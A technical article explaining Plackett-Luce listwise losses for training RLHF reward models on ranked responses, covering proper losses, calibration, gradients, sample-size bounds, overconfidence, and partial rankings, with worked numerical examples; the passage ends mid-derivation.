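# Listwise Plackett-Luce losses for ranked model responses and the choice probabilities they recover

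## Rankings, choice probabilities and proper losses

The Plackett-Luce model assigns a positive number to each item in a set and uses those numbers to calculate the probability of each possible ranking. Researchers in social choice use it to merge many people's rankings into one. Developers of language models use it, or more often its special case for two items, the Bradley-Terry model, to learn from people's judgements of model responses. They do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons by scoring each response, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

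An annotator, human or AI, sees one prompt with K responses to it (the response set) and ranks the responses from best to worst. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Four responses have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Annotators often disagree about the same set, and one annotator may rank it differently a week later, so the learning target is a probability distribution over all possible orders. How much of that distribution a model recovers depends on its training loss.

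### From pairs to whole rankings

Give each response $i$ a score $s_i$, which can be any real number, and call $w_i = e^{s_i}$ its worth, which is always positive. The Bradley-Terry model says how often response $i$ beats response $j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and a score has meaning only relative to the scores of competing responses. The odds of $i$ over $j$ are $w_i / w_j$, so they multiply along a chain. If annotators favour A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, then under the model they must favour A over C at 6 to 1. This restriction on preferences is one way of stating Luce's Product Rule, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) identifies as the classical foundation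 of the model when people choose only between pairs.

Larger sets need an assumption about what happens when more responses appear on the screen. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied one in 1959, and most writers now call it independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses the annotator sees. Write $P_S(i)$ for the probability that she picks $i$ as the best of a set $S$. Then for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $i$ and $j$,

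$$\frac{P_S(i)}{P_S(j)} = \frac{P_T(i)}{P_T(j)}$$

This one condition fixes the form of the choice probabilities. Take the set of all the responses under consideration, pick any response $r$ in it as a reference, and let $w_i$ be the odds of $i$ against $r$ in that set. By IIA, the odds of $i$ against $j$ in every smaller set $S$ must be $w_i / w_j$. The probabilities within $S$ must also add up to one, and only one formula satisfies both requirements:

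$$P_S(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

In machine learning, this expression is called the softmax of the scores. The derivation divides by probabilities, so every response must have a nonzero chance of selection, a condition economists call positivity. In Luce's own version of the axiom, the probability of choosing $i$ from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller set $S$ times the probability of choosing $i$ from $S$ alone. The two versions are equivalent under positivity, which Lambrecht, an economist at Heidelberg, credits to Breitmoser. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues showed in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021) that without positivity, Luce's axiom describes someone who keeps only the options that are optimal under some preference and then breaks ties among them at random. Reward models with finite scores always satisfy positivity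 because every worth is above zero. A more pressing worry is that people do not always obey IIA.

A ranking takes one more step. Suppose the annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains by the same rule, and goes on until one response is left. Each of these successive choices is a stage. If the choices are independent given the worths, the probability of a ranking $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K)$, best first, is the product of the stage probabilities:

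$$P(\pi) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_{\pi_k}}{w_{\pi_k} + w_{\pi_{k+1}} + \cdots + w_{\pi_K}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model. The last factor is always 1, and with two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, characterise the model by these two conditions, Luce's axiom for single choices and repeated selection from the remainder. An annotator can satisfy the axiom whenever she picks a favourite and still not build her rankings from the top down. If she starts by striking out the worst response, her rankings will in general have a different distribution.

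### Noisy scores

The same model can also be described as a single sort instead of a series of choices. The annotator perceives each response's score plus a random error and sorts the responses by these perceived values. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, with cumulative distribution function $\exp(-e^{-g})$, the sorted list follows the Plackett-Luce model with the original scores. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Yellott (1977) in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*.

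A change of variable shows why it holds. Let $X_i$ be the perceived value of response $i$ and put $T_i = e^{-X_i}$. Then $T_i$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-w_i t}$, so it has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random with rate $w_i$. A larger perceived value means a shorter wait, so the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. Clock $i$ rings first with probability equal to its share of the total rate, which is the softmax formula. Because the waiting times are memoryless, the remaining clocks keep the same rates after the first one rings, and the same argument gives the second stage, then the third.

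Anyone can sample rankings from a trained model by adding Gumbel noise to its scores and sorting. This description requires annotators' errors to be independent across responses and equally large for all of them. Some other noise distributions also yield exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, but for sets of three or more, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent noise that yields the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

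### A worked example

Let responses A, B and C have worths 6, 3 and 1, or scores of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The worths sum to 10, so A is ranked first with probability 6/10. With A removed, the remaining worths sum to 4, so B is ranked second with probability 3/4. The ranking ABC therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The probabilities of the other five rankings are calculated the same way.

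| Ranking | First stage | Second stage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6/10 | 3/4 | 0.450 |
| ACB | 6/10 | 1/4 | 0.150 |
| BAC | 3/10 | 6/7 | 0.257 |
| BCA | 3/10 | 1/7 | 0.043 |
| CAB | 1/10 | 6/9 | 0.067 |
| CBA | 1/10 | 3/9 | 0.033 |

Adding rows gives the top-choice and pairwise probabilities. A comes first in ABC and ACB, which add up to 0.6; the same kind of sum gives 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, which add up to 0.667, or 2/3. A ranks above C with probability 6/7, about 0.857, and B ranks above C with probability 3/4. Bradley-Terry gives the same pairwise probabilities directly from the worths, as 6/(6+3), 6/(6+1) and 3/(3+1).

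Under Plackett-Luce, the odds between two responses are the same in every subset that contains both. If annotators see only A and B, the odds favor A by 2 to 1. If they see all three responses, A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 of ranking first, so the odds between them are still 2 to 1. If they rank all three and C is then deleted from the lists, A ranks above B in two thirds of them. Li and colleagues use the term "context-independent preference" for this agreement between ranking a subset and deleting items from a full ranking, and they point out that it is a weaker property than Luce's axiom. Any model that sorts independent noisy scores has it, because removing C removes only C's error. Plackett-Luce also keeps the odds of first place constant across subsets. Where Plackett-Luce holds, a developer can pool response sets of different sizes in one training run without correction.

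### Three targets

A developer may want the probability of every complete ranking, only the top-choice probabilities, or only the pairwise ones. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate prediction targets. Adding up the probabilities of the relevant rankings gives the top-choice and pairwise probabilities, as in the example, but neither set determines the full ranking distribution.

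For top choices, suppose 60% of annotators rank ABC, 30% rank BAC and 10% rank CAB. The first-place probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the worked example, but A now beats B with probability 0.7 instead of 0.667, and B beats C with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75. For pairs, Thies and colleagues give a case in which all six rankings of three items are equally likely, while a model puts 1/3 on one ranking, 1/3 on its exact reverse and 1/12 on each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is one half in both distributions, even though the model assigns the wrong probability to all six rankings.

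The targets also differ in size. With nine responses, the full distribution has 362,879 free parameters, the pairwise probabilities have 36 and the top-choice probabilities have 8. A Plackett-Luce model also has only 8, because adding the same constant to all nine scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The top-choice probabilities therefore determine the model's whole distribution, which is the reason for using it. But this assumes that annotators' full rankings follow the model, which their top choices alone do not establish.

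### Proper losses

A loss $\ell(p, y)$ is the penalty for predicting the distribution $p$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Suppose outcomes really follow a distribution $q$. The loss is proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\ell(q, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\ell(p, y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

The loss is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$. Statisticians often reverse the definition and speak of proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define them for a score that the forecaster maximises. Most of the more recent literature flips the sign and minimises the score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

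The standard example is the log loss, $\ell(p, y) = -\log p(y)$. Its expected excess over the loss of the true distribution is $\sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. In the worked example, predicting the true top-choice probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.898 (with natural logarithms), and an overconfident prediction of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 1.003. The loss $1 - p(y)$ instead rewards overconfidence. Its expected value is 0.54 for the true probabilities but only 0.40 for a prediction that puts all the probability on A. A model that minimised this loss would assign probability 1 to the most popular response even when annotators disagree.

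Whether a loss is proper or strictly proper depends on the target. The log loss on complete rankings is strictly proper for the full ranking distribution, which determines the top-choice and pairwise probabilities. The log loss on the first-ranked response alone is strictly proper for top-choice probabilities, but it is proper and not strictly proper for the full distribution. For example, predicting either the 60-30-10 population above or the Plackett-Luce population with worths 6, 3 and 1 gives an expected loss of 0.898, whichever of them is the true one. Similarly, the log loss on whether $i$ beats $j$ is strictly proper for that pairwise probability, but it gives the same expected loss for any two ranking distributions that share that probability.

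Ruling out most distributions in advance changes this conclusion. Cranko, Williamson and Nock (2019), in *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions*, state the inequality relative to a family, so that both $p$ and $q$ must come from it. Within the Plackett-Luce family, the top-choice probabilities determine the worths up to a common factor, and the worths determine the whole distribution over rankings. The loss on first choices is therefore strictly proper for whole rankings relative to that family, and so is the sum of the losses on all the pairs. As long as annotators follow Plackett-Luce, a developer with unlimited data could use any of the three log losses and arrive at the same probabilities. The choice between them then depends on how much data each needs and on what happens when annotators don't follow Plackett-Luce.

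### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns the same probability, the event occurs with that frequency. For example, of all the pairs in which a reward model gives the first response a 75% chance of winning, the first response should win 75%. For rankings, there are several versions of this requirement, depending on whether cases are grouped by a single probability or by the whole predicted distribution. A model can be calibrated without giving the true probability for each pair. If the display order is random, a model that gives every pair an even chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which response is better.

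Training on a strictly proper loss does not always yield a calibrated model. The loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but training searches a limited family of models that may not include them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that such training ensures calibration folklore, and gives a counterexample with one input variable and two classes. Half the cases belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1; the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps, and the best such curve rises steadily between −1 and 1, where the true probability is constant. The family does contain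 a calibrated model, the constant prediction of one half, but minimising the log loss does not select it because the S-curve has a lower loss.

A reward model's network may be unable to represent the right scores, and even with the best possible scores, the Plackett-Luce formula may not describe how annotators rank.

The inequality concerns an expected value over the true distribution, but training minimises an average over the rankings the developer has collected. If ten annotators each pick a favourite from the worked example, the share who pick A has a standard error of about 0.15 around the true 0.6, and a model that reproduced the sample would reproduce this error. Many response sets are ranked by only one annotator. If that ranking is ABC, a sufficiently flexible model lowers its training loss by pushing the three scores further apart, and the loss approaches zero as the predicted probability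 of ABC approaches 1, although the true probability is 0.45. Lambert gives this overfitting as the reason developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data. Błasiok and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small training sets so closely that a low training loss no longer implied a low loss on new images.

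Their paper also has a positive result, which is perhaps more useful to a practitioner than the counterexample. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether one response beats another, and any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities can lower its expected loss. If the cases that receive 0.9 turn out positive only 75% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 lowers the loss. If each probability already matches how often the cases that receive it turn out positive, no replacement can lower the loss. So a model can be far from the best possible predictor and still be calibrated, provided that no remapping of its probabilities lowers its expected loss on fresh data.

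### Probabilities or only an order

A loss may recover the order of the responses perfectly without recovering any of the probabilities. For example, doubling all three scores in the worked example changes the worths to 36, 9 and 1, but the most likely ranking is still ABC. Every comparison of two scores also comes out as before, so any measure of accuracy that checks only which response scored higher stays the same. However, A's chance of first place rises from 0.6 to 0.783, and B's chance of beating C rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

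A developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the order within each response set, but someone who wants to know whether annotators agree on the winner or are nearly evenly split needs the probabilities. High accuracy is only partial evidence that a reward model supplies them. Thies and colleagues checked this on RewardBench 2, where reward models score four candidate responses per prompt, by converting the scores into top-choice probabilities with the Plackett-Luce formula. The better-calibrated models also tended to pick the right response more often, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

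## Training on complete rankings with the Plackett-Luce likelihood

The full-ranking loss is the negative log of the probability that Plackett-Luce assigns to the annotator's ranking. Information-retrieval researchers call it ListMLE. The probability is a product of stage probabilities, so its negative log is a sum:

$$L(s;\pi) = -\log P(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\pi_j}} - s_{\pi_k}\right]$$

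Each bracket is the softmax loss of a classifier. The classes are the responses still available at that stage, and the correct label is the response the annotator placed next. The sum stops at $K-1$ because only one response remains at the last stage. With the worths 6, 3 and 1 from the earlier example, the ranking ABC has a loss of $-\log 0.6 - \log 0.75 = 0.80$, and the reverse ranking CBA has a loss of $-\log 0.1 - \log \tfrac{1}{3} = 3.40$.

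### Gradient and convexity

Take one bracket and differentiate it with respect to the score $s_i$. The logarithm gives the softmax probability of $i$ at that stage, and the second term gives $-1$ if the annotator chose $i$ there. Each stage therefore contributes the predicted choice minus the actual one, until the annotator places $i$ and it drops out. Write $r_i$ for the place of $i$ in the ranking and $p_k(i)$ for its probability at stage $k$. Then

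$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{r_i} p_k(i) - 1$$

For the response in last place, the sum includes the final stage, where its probability is 1 and cancels the $-1$.

For the ranking ABC, the derivatives are −0.40 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.35 for C. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so A goes up and C goes down. B hardly moves because losing to A adds 0.30 to its derivative and beating C subtracts 0.25. The three derivatives always sum to zero because the predicted probabilities and the actual choices each sum to one at every stage.

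The derivative for the first-placed response never falls below −1, but for a high-scoring response in last place it can approach $K-1$, because that response was a likely choice at every stage and was never chosen. With nine responses, an annotator who carelessly ranks a strong response last can move its score up to eight times as far as ranking a response first could.

Han and Xu set the gradient to zero to get a condition on the best-fitting scores. Each response's predicted probabilities, summed over the stages at which it was available, must average 1 across all the rankings that contain it. The true scores satisfy the same condition in expectation.

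For convexity, move the scores in some direction $v$, so that $s_i$ changes at rate $v_i$. The second derivative of one stage's loss is

$$\sum_i p_k(i)\,v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_k(i)\,v_i\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of $v$ under the stage probabilities and so is never negative. It is zero only if $v_i$ is the same for every remaining response. At the first stage all the responses remain, so the loss curves upward in every direction except the common shift. It follows that gradient descent on the scores cannot settle in a false minimum. The result extends to any parameters on which the scores depend linearly, such as the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed. It does not extend to the weights further down.

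### A training update

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of a response into a single number.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, each with its response set and ranking.
2. Run the network on every response together with its prompt and collect the K scores.
3. Sort the scores into the annotator's order and subtract the largest one from all of them, which prevents numerical overflow and changes no probability.
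4. Go through the list from last place to first, keeping a running sum of the exponentials. This one pass yields the denominators of all the stages.
5. Add up the stage losses and average over the prompts in the batch.
6. Backpropagate and update the weights.

Almost all the computation is in the network, which needs K forward and K backward passes per prompt. After sorting, computing the loss takes time proportional to K. Memory can be a tighter limit than computing time, because the denominators combine scores from different responses and the simplest implementation holds all K responses in memory at once. If they don't all fit, a developer can compute the scores first, calculate the K derivatives from the formula above, and then process the responses again one at a time, which requires a second forward pass for each.

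Exact standard errors are hard to compute for long rankings. Han and Xu's formula for the variance of a maximum-likelihood score sums over possible orders, so the computation grows with K factorial. For this reason, they abandoned the full likelihood for their horse-racing data, which had races of 14 horses.

### What the loss recovers

Treat each of the K! possible rankings as one class. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, give the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the excess expected log loss for any finite number of classes. The proof that this excess is positive takes one line. If the true distribution is $q$ and the prediction is $p$, then, summing over the rankings with $q(\pi) > 0$,

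$$\sum_{\pi} q(\pi)\log\frac{q(\pi)}{p(\pi)} \;\ge\; \sum_{\pi} q(\pi)\left(1-\frac{p(\pi)}{q(\pi)}\right) = 1-\sum_{\pi} p(\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first step uses $\log x \ge 1 - 1/x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. The excess is therefore zero only if $p$ equals $q$ on every ranking that can occur. Those probabilities sum to 1, so both distributions give the other rankings zero probability. The log loss is therefore strictly proper over all ranking distributions.

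This proof assumes a predictor that can output any distribution over rankings, for example by applying a softmax to a separate score for each of the K! rankings. A reward model has only K scores, which the Plackett-Luce formula always turns into a Plackett-Luce distribution.

The minimiser within that family is still unique, up to adding the same constant to every score, because the expected loss is an average of functions that curve upward in every direction except that common shift. A minimum exists whenever every ranking has positive probability, because moving the scores apart in any direction makes the loss on some ranking grow without limit.

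Suppose annotators follow Plackett-Luce with true scores $s^*$. The expected loss at any other scores $s$ exceeds the loss at $s^*$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two ranking distributions, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. A model that minimises the loss therefore recovers $s^*$ up to a constant and gives the correct probability for every ranking, top choice and pairwise comparison. If annotators do not follow Plackett-Luce, the minimiser is the Plackett-Luce distribution closest to theirs in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and at least some of its ranking probabilities are wrong.

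Counting free parameters shows how strong the condition is.

| Responses | Any ranking distribution | Plackett-Luce | Equations Plackett-Luce imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 8 | 362,871 |

For a single pair, Plackett-Luce doesn't restrict the choice probabilities, since any probability of A beating B corresponds to some difference in scores. With three responses, the five parameters of an unrestricted distribution over rankings are two top-choice probabilities and three splits over second place, one for each possible winner. Plackett-Luce derives all three splits from the top-choice probabilities. In the worked example, B must take second place 3/4 of the time when A wins, and A must take it 6/7 of the time when B wins and 2/3 of the time when C wins. If an annotator population has the same top-choice probabilities but differs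 on any of these splits, Plackett-Luce can't represent its rankings exactly.

With four responses, a distribution over complete rankings has 3 free probabilities for first place, 8 for second and 12 for third. Under Plackett-Luce, annotators who rank A and B in the top two places must split between C and D in the same proportions whichever of A and B came first, and in those same proportions when they see only C and D. There is little reason to expect human rankings to satisfy all twenty of the model's restrictions on second and third place exactly, so what matters in practice is how large the departures are.

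### Learning from a limited number of rankings

The properness result concerns unlimited data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error that remains after training on $n$ ranked prompts. They assume that rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly and that the true score of a response is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In a language model, the features would be the outputs of the network with its last layer removed, so their theory covers the training of that layer alone. They also cap the length of the feature vectors at $L$ and the length of the weight vector at $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the full-ranking loss satisfy

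$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-4LB}$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that handles directions the data do not cover. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the feature differences over all pairs of responses in the training data. When $\lambda$ is negligible, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences across those pairs. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound.

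The bound's constants are too large for planning a data budget. If every score lies between −2 and 2, so that $LB = 2$, the factor $1/\gamma$ is about 3,000. The bound also gets worse as K, the number of responses ranked per prompt, increases, even though a longer ranking contains more information. Zhu and colleagues think this dependence on K is probably loose, and they consider only short rankings because people find long ones difficult. They also show that an estimator that splits rankings into pairs converges to the same weights, though it is less efficient in large samples.

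Zhu and colleagues also show that always picking the response with the highest learned score can work poorly. They construct a case with four responses in which this rule loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for every sample size above one. Their proof is for pairwise comparisons, which are rankings with K = 2. The bound above averages over pairs in the data, so the error can still be large on a response that annotators rarely saw, and picking the highest score favours whichever response the model has overestimated.

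Their remedy is to take all the weight vectors that are plausible given the data, score each policy by the lowest reward that any of them implies, and choose the policy with the highest score. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their simulations, with between 10 and 500 samples and 100 repetitions of each size, the weights converge and this pessimistic policy improves, but the greedy policy stays bad. They consider InstructGPT's penalty for moving too far from the original model similarly cautious. Even when Plackett-Luce holds, therefore, accurate probabilities on the training distribution do not make the top-scoring response safe to trust.

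Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early models trained with RLHF, used a K-wise loss based on Plackett-Luce, according to Lambert. He adds that developers have modified the standard pairwise loss in many ways without settling on a best practice. Starling is evidence that the full-ranking loss is workable at those sizes, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

### Whether rankings teach an absolute scale

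The full-ranking loss cannot teach a reward model an absolute scale, even though a ranking of several responses contains more information than a single comparison. Adding a constant to every score in a response set changes no probability and so leaves the loss unchanged. Rankings of three excellent responses and of three terrible ones can produce exactly the same data. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss does not determine the gap between the scores of responses to two different prompts. A developer therefore cannot rely on this loss alone to make scores comparable across prompts, or to justify discarding every response below a fixed threshold.

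Zhu and colleagues show the same thing with an example in a linear model. Two responses to a prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference, and no number of comparisons between them can reveal its weight. Anything that depends only on the prompt drops out in the same way.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, relies on this invariance. Its formula for the reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt and is very hard to compute. This term is the same for all K responses, so it cancels at every stage of the Plackett-Luce likelihood and does not appear in the training loss.

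The size of a score difference is meaningful because a gap of 1 always corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly describes the loss as capturing relative margins. This advantage is not specific to lists, since Bradley-Terry training on pairs fixes the same unit. The gaps also depend on how much annotators disagree, so they would all widen if annotators became more consistent, even if the responses stayed the same.

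A trained network may still give good answers higher scores across prompts, since it uses the same weights for every prompt. This depends on how the network generalises, so the developer would have to check it with other data. For the network to learn a common level, annotators must grade responses on a fixed scale or compare responses to different prompts. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to comparisons across prompts.

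### One ranking per prompt and overconfident scores

The expected loss has a minimum whenever every ranking can occur, but the loss on a small sample often has none. Suppose that some group of responses ranks above all the others in every ranking collected for a prompt. Raising the group's scores by the same amount increases the probability of the observed choices at the stages where its members are chosen, and doesn't change the probabilities at later stages. The training loss therefore keeps falling as those scores rise, without ever reaching a minimum.

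A single ranking always has this property, because its first response is such a group, and several rankings often have it too. If three annotators draw their rankings from the worked example, there is about a 50% chance that they all agree on the winner or all agree on the loser, which makes the best-fitting scores infinite. With ten annotators, the chance is still about 4%. Han and Xu guarantee finite estimates when the comparisons connect the items densely enough, as when horses meet again in many races, but a model response may appear in only one ranking. Zhu and colleagues rule out infinite estimates by capping the weights.

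A reward model shares its parameters across prompts, which limits how wide the score gaps grow. If the network gives similar scores to similar response sets, a ranking of ABC on one prompt and BAC on a closely related one push the gap between A and B in opposite directions, much as two disagreeing annotators of the same prompt would. A more flexible network can better distinguish the two prompts and fit each ranking with a wide gap. Longer training then widens the gaps further, since the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero.

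In the following table, we multiply the true scores from the worked example by a constant. The table compares the resulting loss on the one training ranking, ABC, with the expected loss on new rankings from the same population.

| Scores multiplied by | Predicted probability of ABC | Loss on ABC | Expected loss on new rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
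| 2 | 0.704 | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.929 | 0.07 | 2.68 |

The training loss improves with each row of the table. The expected loss on new rankings is lowest at the true scores. At four times those scores, it is much worse than for a model that gives every response the same score. Accuracy on new pairs is the same in the last three rows, at about 76%.

A developer can see this pattern during training by computing the full-ranking loss on held-out prompts. One ranking per prompt is enough, because the average over many prompts estimates the expected loss. If the held-out loss rises while the held-out accuracy stays level, the scores are spreading too far, and the developer should go back to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss or shrink the scores by a constant factor fitted to held-out rankings.

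The level of the held-out loss is harder to interpret than changes in it, because part of the loss comes from disagreement among annotators that no model can remove. A fixed reference point is $\log K!$, the loss of a model that gives all $K$ responses equal scores, which is 1.79 for three responses, 3.18 for four and 12.80 for nine. A model with a higher held-out loss than this has worse ranking probabilities than the equal-score model, even if it usually scores the top-ranked response highest.

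## Training on top choices, partial rankings and ties

Annotators often give less than a complete ranking. Some mark only the best response, some order the best few and leave the rest unranked, and some sort the responses into groups or call two of them equal. Plackett-Luce assigns a probability to each of these labels except ties, which need an extension of the model. The loss is the negative log of that probability.

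### Only the best response marked

When the annotator marks response $b$ as the best of $K$, the loss is the first term of the full-ranking loss:

$$L = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j} - s_b$$

This top-choice loss has only one stage, so one careless label cannot produce a derivative larger than 1 in absolute value. In *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, Fan, Lou and colleagues treat top-choice data as Plackett-Luce rankings with only the first choice observed. ListNet, covered later, applies the same softmax to soft targets.

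The top-choice loss needs a much weaker assumption than the full-ranking loss. Suppose annotators choose from a fixed response set with probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_K$, all above zero. Setting $s_i = \log q_i$ makes the softmax return these probabilities, so K scores can express any such top-choice distribution. Because the log loss is strictly proper, it is minimised when the predicted probabilities equal $q$. This holds however annotators make their choices, even if they violate IIA or build their rankings from the bottom up.

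The assumption matters again when a developer uses the scores for anything else. In the earlier 60-30-10 population, the top-choice loss learns worths in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which give the right top-choice probabilities but the wrong pairwise ones. Likewise, if the developer removes C and applies the softmax to A and B, the result is right only if removing C leaves the odds between them unchanged, which the developer cannot test with top choices from the full set.

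The restriction to a fixed response set also matters during training. A reward model usually scores each response independently of its competitors, so a response that appears in two different sets for the same prompt gets the same score in both. This reimposes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) across those sets.

Top choices are quick to collect but less informative than full rankings. If Plackett-Luce holds and responses A, B and C have worths 6, 3 and 1, a developer with a large sample needs about 1.3 times as many top choices as full rankings to estimate the score gap between A and B equally precisely. For the gap between B and C, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many, because neither response is often the top choice.

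Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, use this loss to train language models on instructions with many constraints. They group one response to the full instruction with several responses to versions that have a constraint removed or reversed. The response to the full instruction is always the designated winner, so there is no annotator disagreement for the probabilities to match, and the loss only trains the model to score the compliant response higher.

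### The first k ranked

If the annotator orders the best $k$ responses and leaves the others, the loss keeps the first $k$ stages:

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{k}\left[\log\sum_{j=m}^{K} e^{s_{\pi_j}} - s_{\pi_m}\right]$$

The unranked responses stay in every denominator because the annotator could have chosen them. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) gives the product of the k choice probabilities as the exact probability of a top-k list.

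Leaving out the stages the annotator skipped is exact because the probabilities of all the ways to complete the list sum to one. With one response left, the only completion has probability 1. Now suppose the claim holds for any $n-1$ remaining responses, and take $n$ responses whose worths $w_i$ sum to $W$. The completions that place response $i$ next have a combined probability of $w_i/W$ times 1, and adding over $i$ gives $W/W = 1$. The skipped stages therefore multiply the likelihood by 1 and add nothing to the loss.

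A top-k list differs from a complete ranking of only k responses. An annotator who names the best two of nine responses has preferred both to the other seven, while one who saw only two responses has made a single comparison. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modelling rankings in R* that the two kinds of data have different likelihoods and that most software packages support only one of them. A developer who deletes the unranked responses from a top-k list before training therefore uses the wrong likelihood for that data.

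Developers can also truncate complete rankings to the top $k$ places, for example because annotators order the bottom places carelessly. If the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, any fixed $k$ leads to the same worths in the limit. If they don't, only $k=1$ keeps the guarantee described above. With $k=2$, for example, nine responses have 72 possible ordered lists, and hence 71 free probabilities, but the model has only 8 free parameters.

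### Groups without an internal order

An annotator may sort the responses into good and bad without ordering either group. The probability of this label is the total probability of all rankings that put every good response above every bad one. For each ordering of the good responses, the conditional probabilities of the bad responses' orderings sum to one, so the sum only needs to run over orderings of the good responses.

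For "A and B above C" with worths 6, 3 and 1, the compatible rankings are ABC and BAC:

$$\frac{6}{10}\cdot\frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{10}\cdot\frac{6}{7} = 0.450 + 0.257 = 0.707$$

The loss is $-\log 0.707 = 0.35$. With $k$ good responses the sum has $k!$ terms, but a recursion over subsets avoids listing them. Let $V$ be the total worth of the bad group and $F(S)$ the probability that the good responses in $S$, the ones still unplaced, all come before any bad response. Then

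$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i}{V+\sum_{j\in S}w_j}\,F(S\setminus\{i\}),\qquad F(\varnothing)=1$$

This takes $2^k$ values instead of $k!$ terms. The loss is still convex in the scores because, in the noisy-score description, the label confines the perceived values to a convex region. The Gumbel density is log-concave, so the log-probability of that region is concave in the scores.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, consider the exact sum infeasible even for moderate $k$. They work on recommender systems, where a user may have liked many items. Their surrogate imagines $k$ independent draws from the softmax over all K items, with replacement, and takes the probability that each good item comes up exactly once:

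$$k!\prod_{i\in G}\frac{w_i}{W}$$

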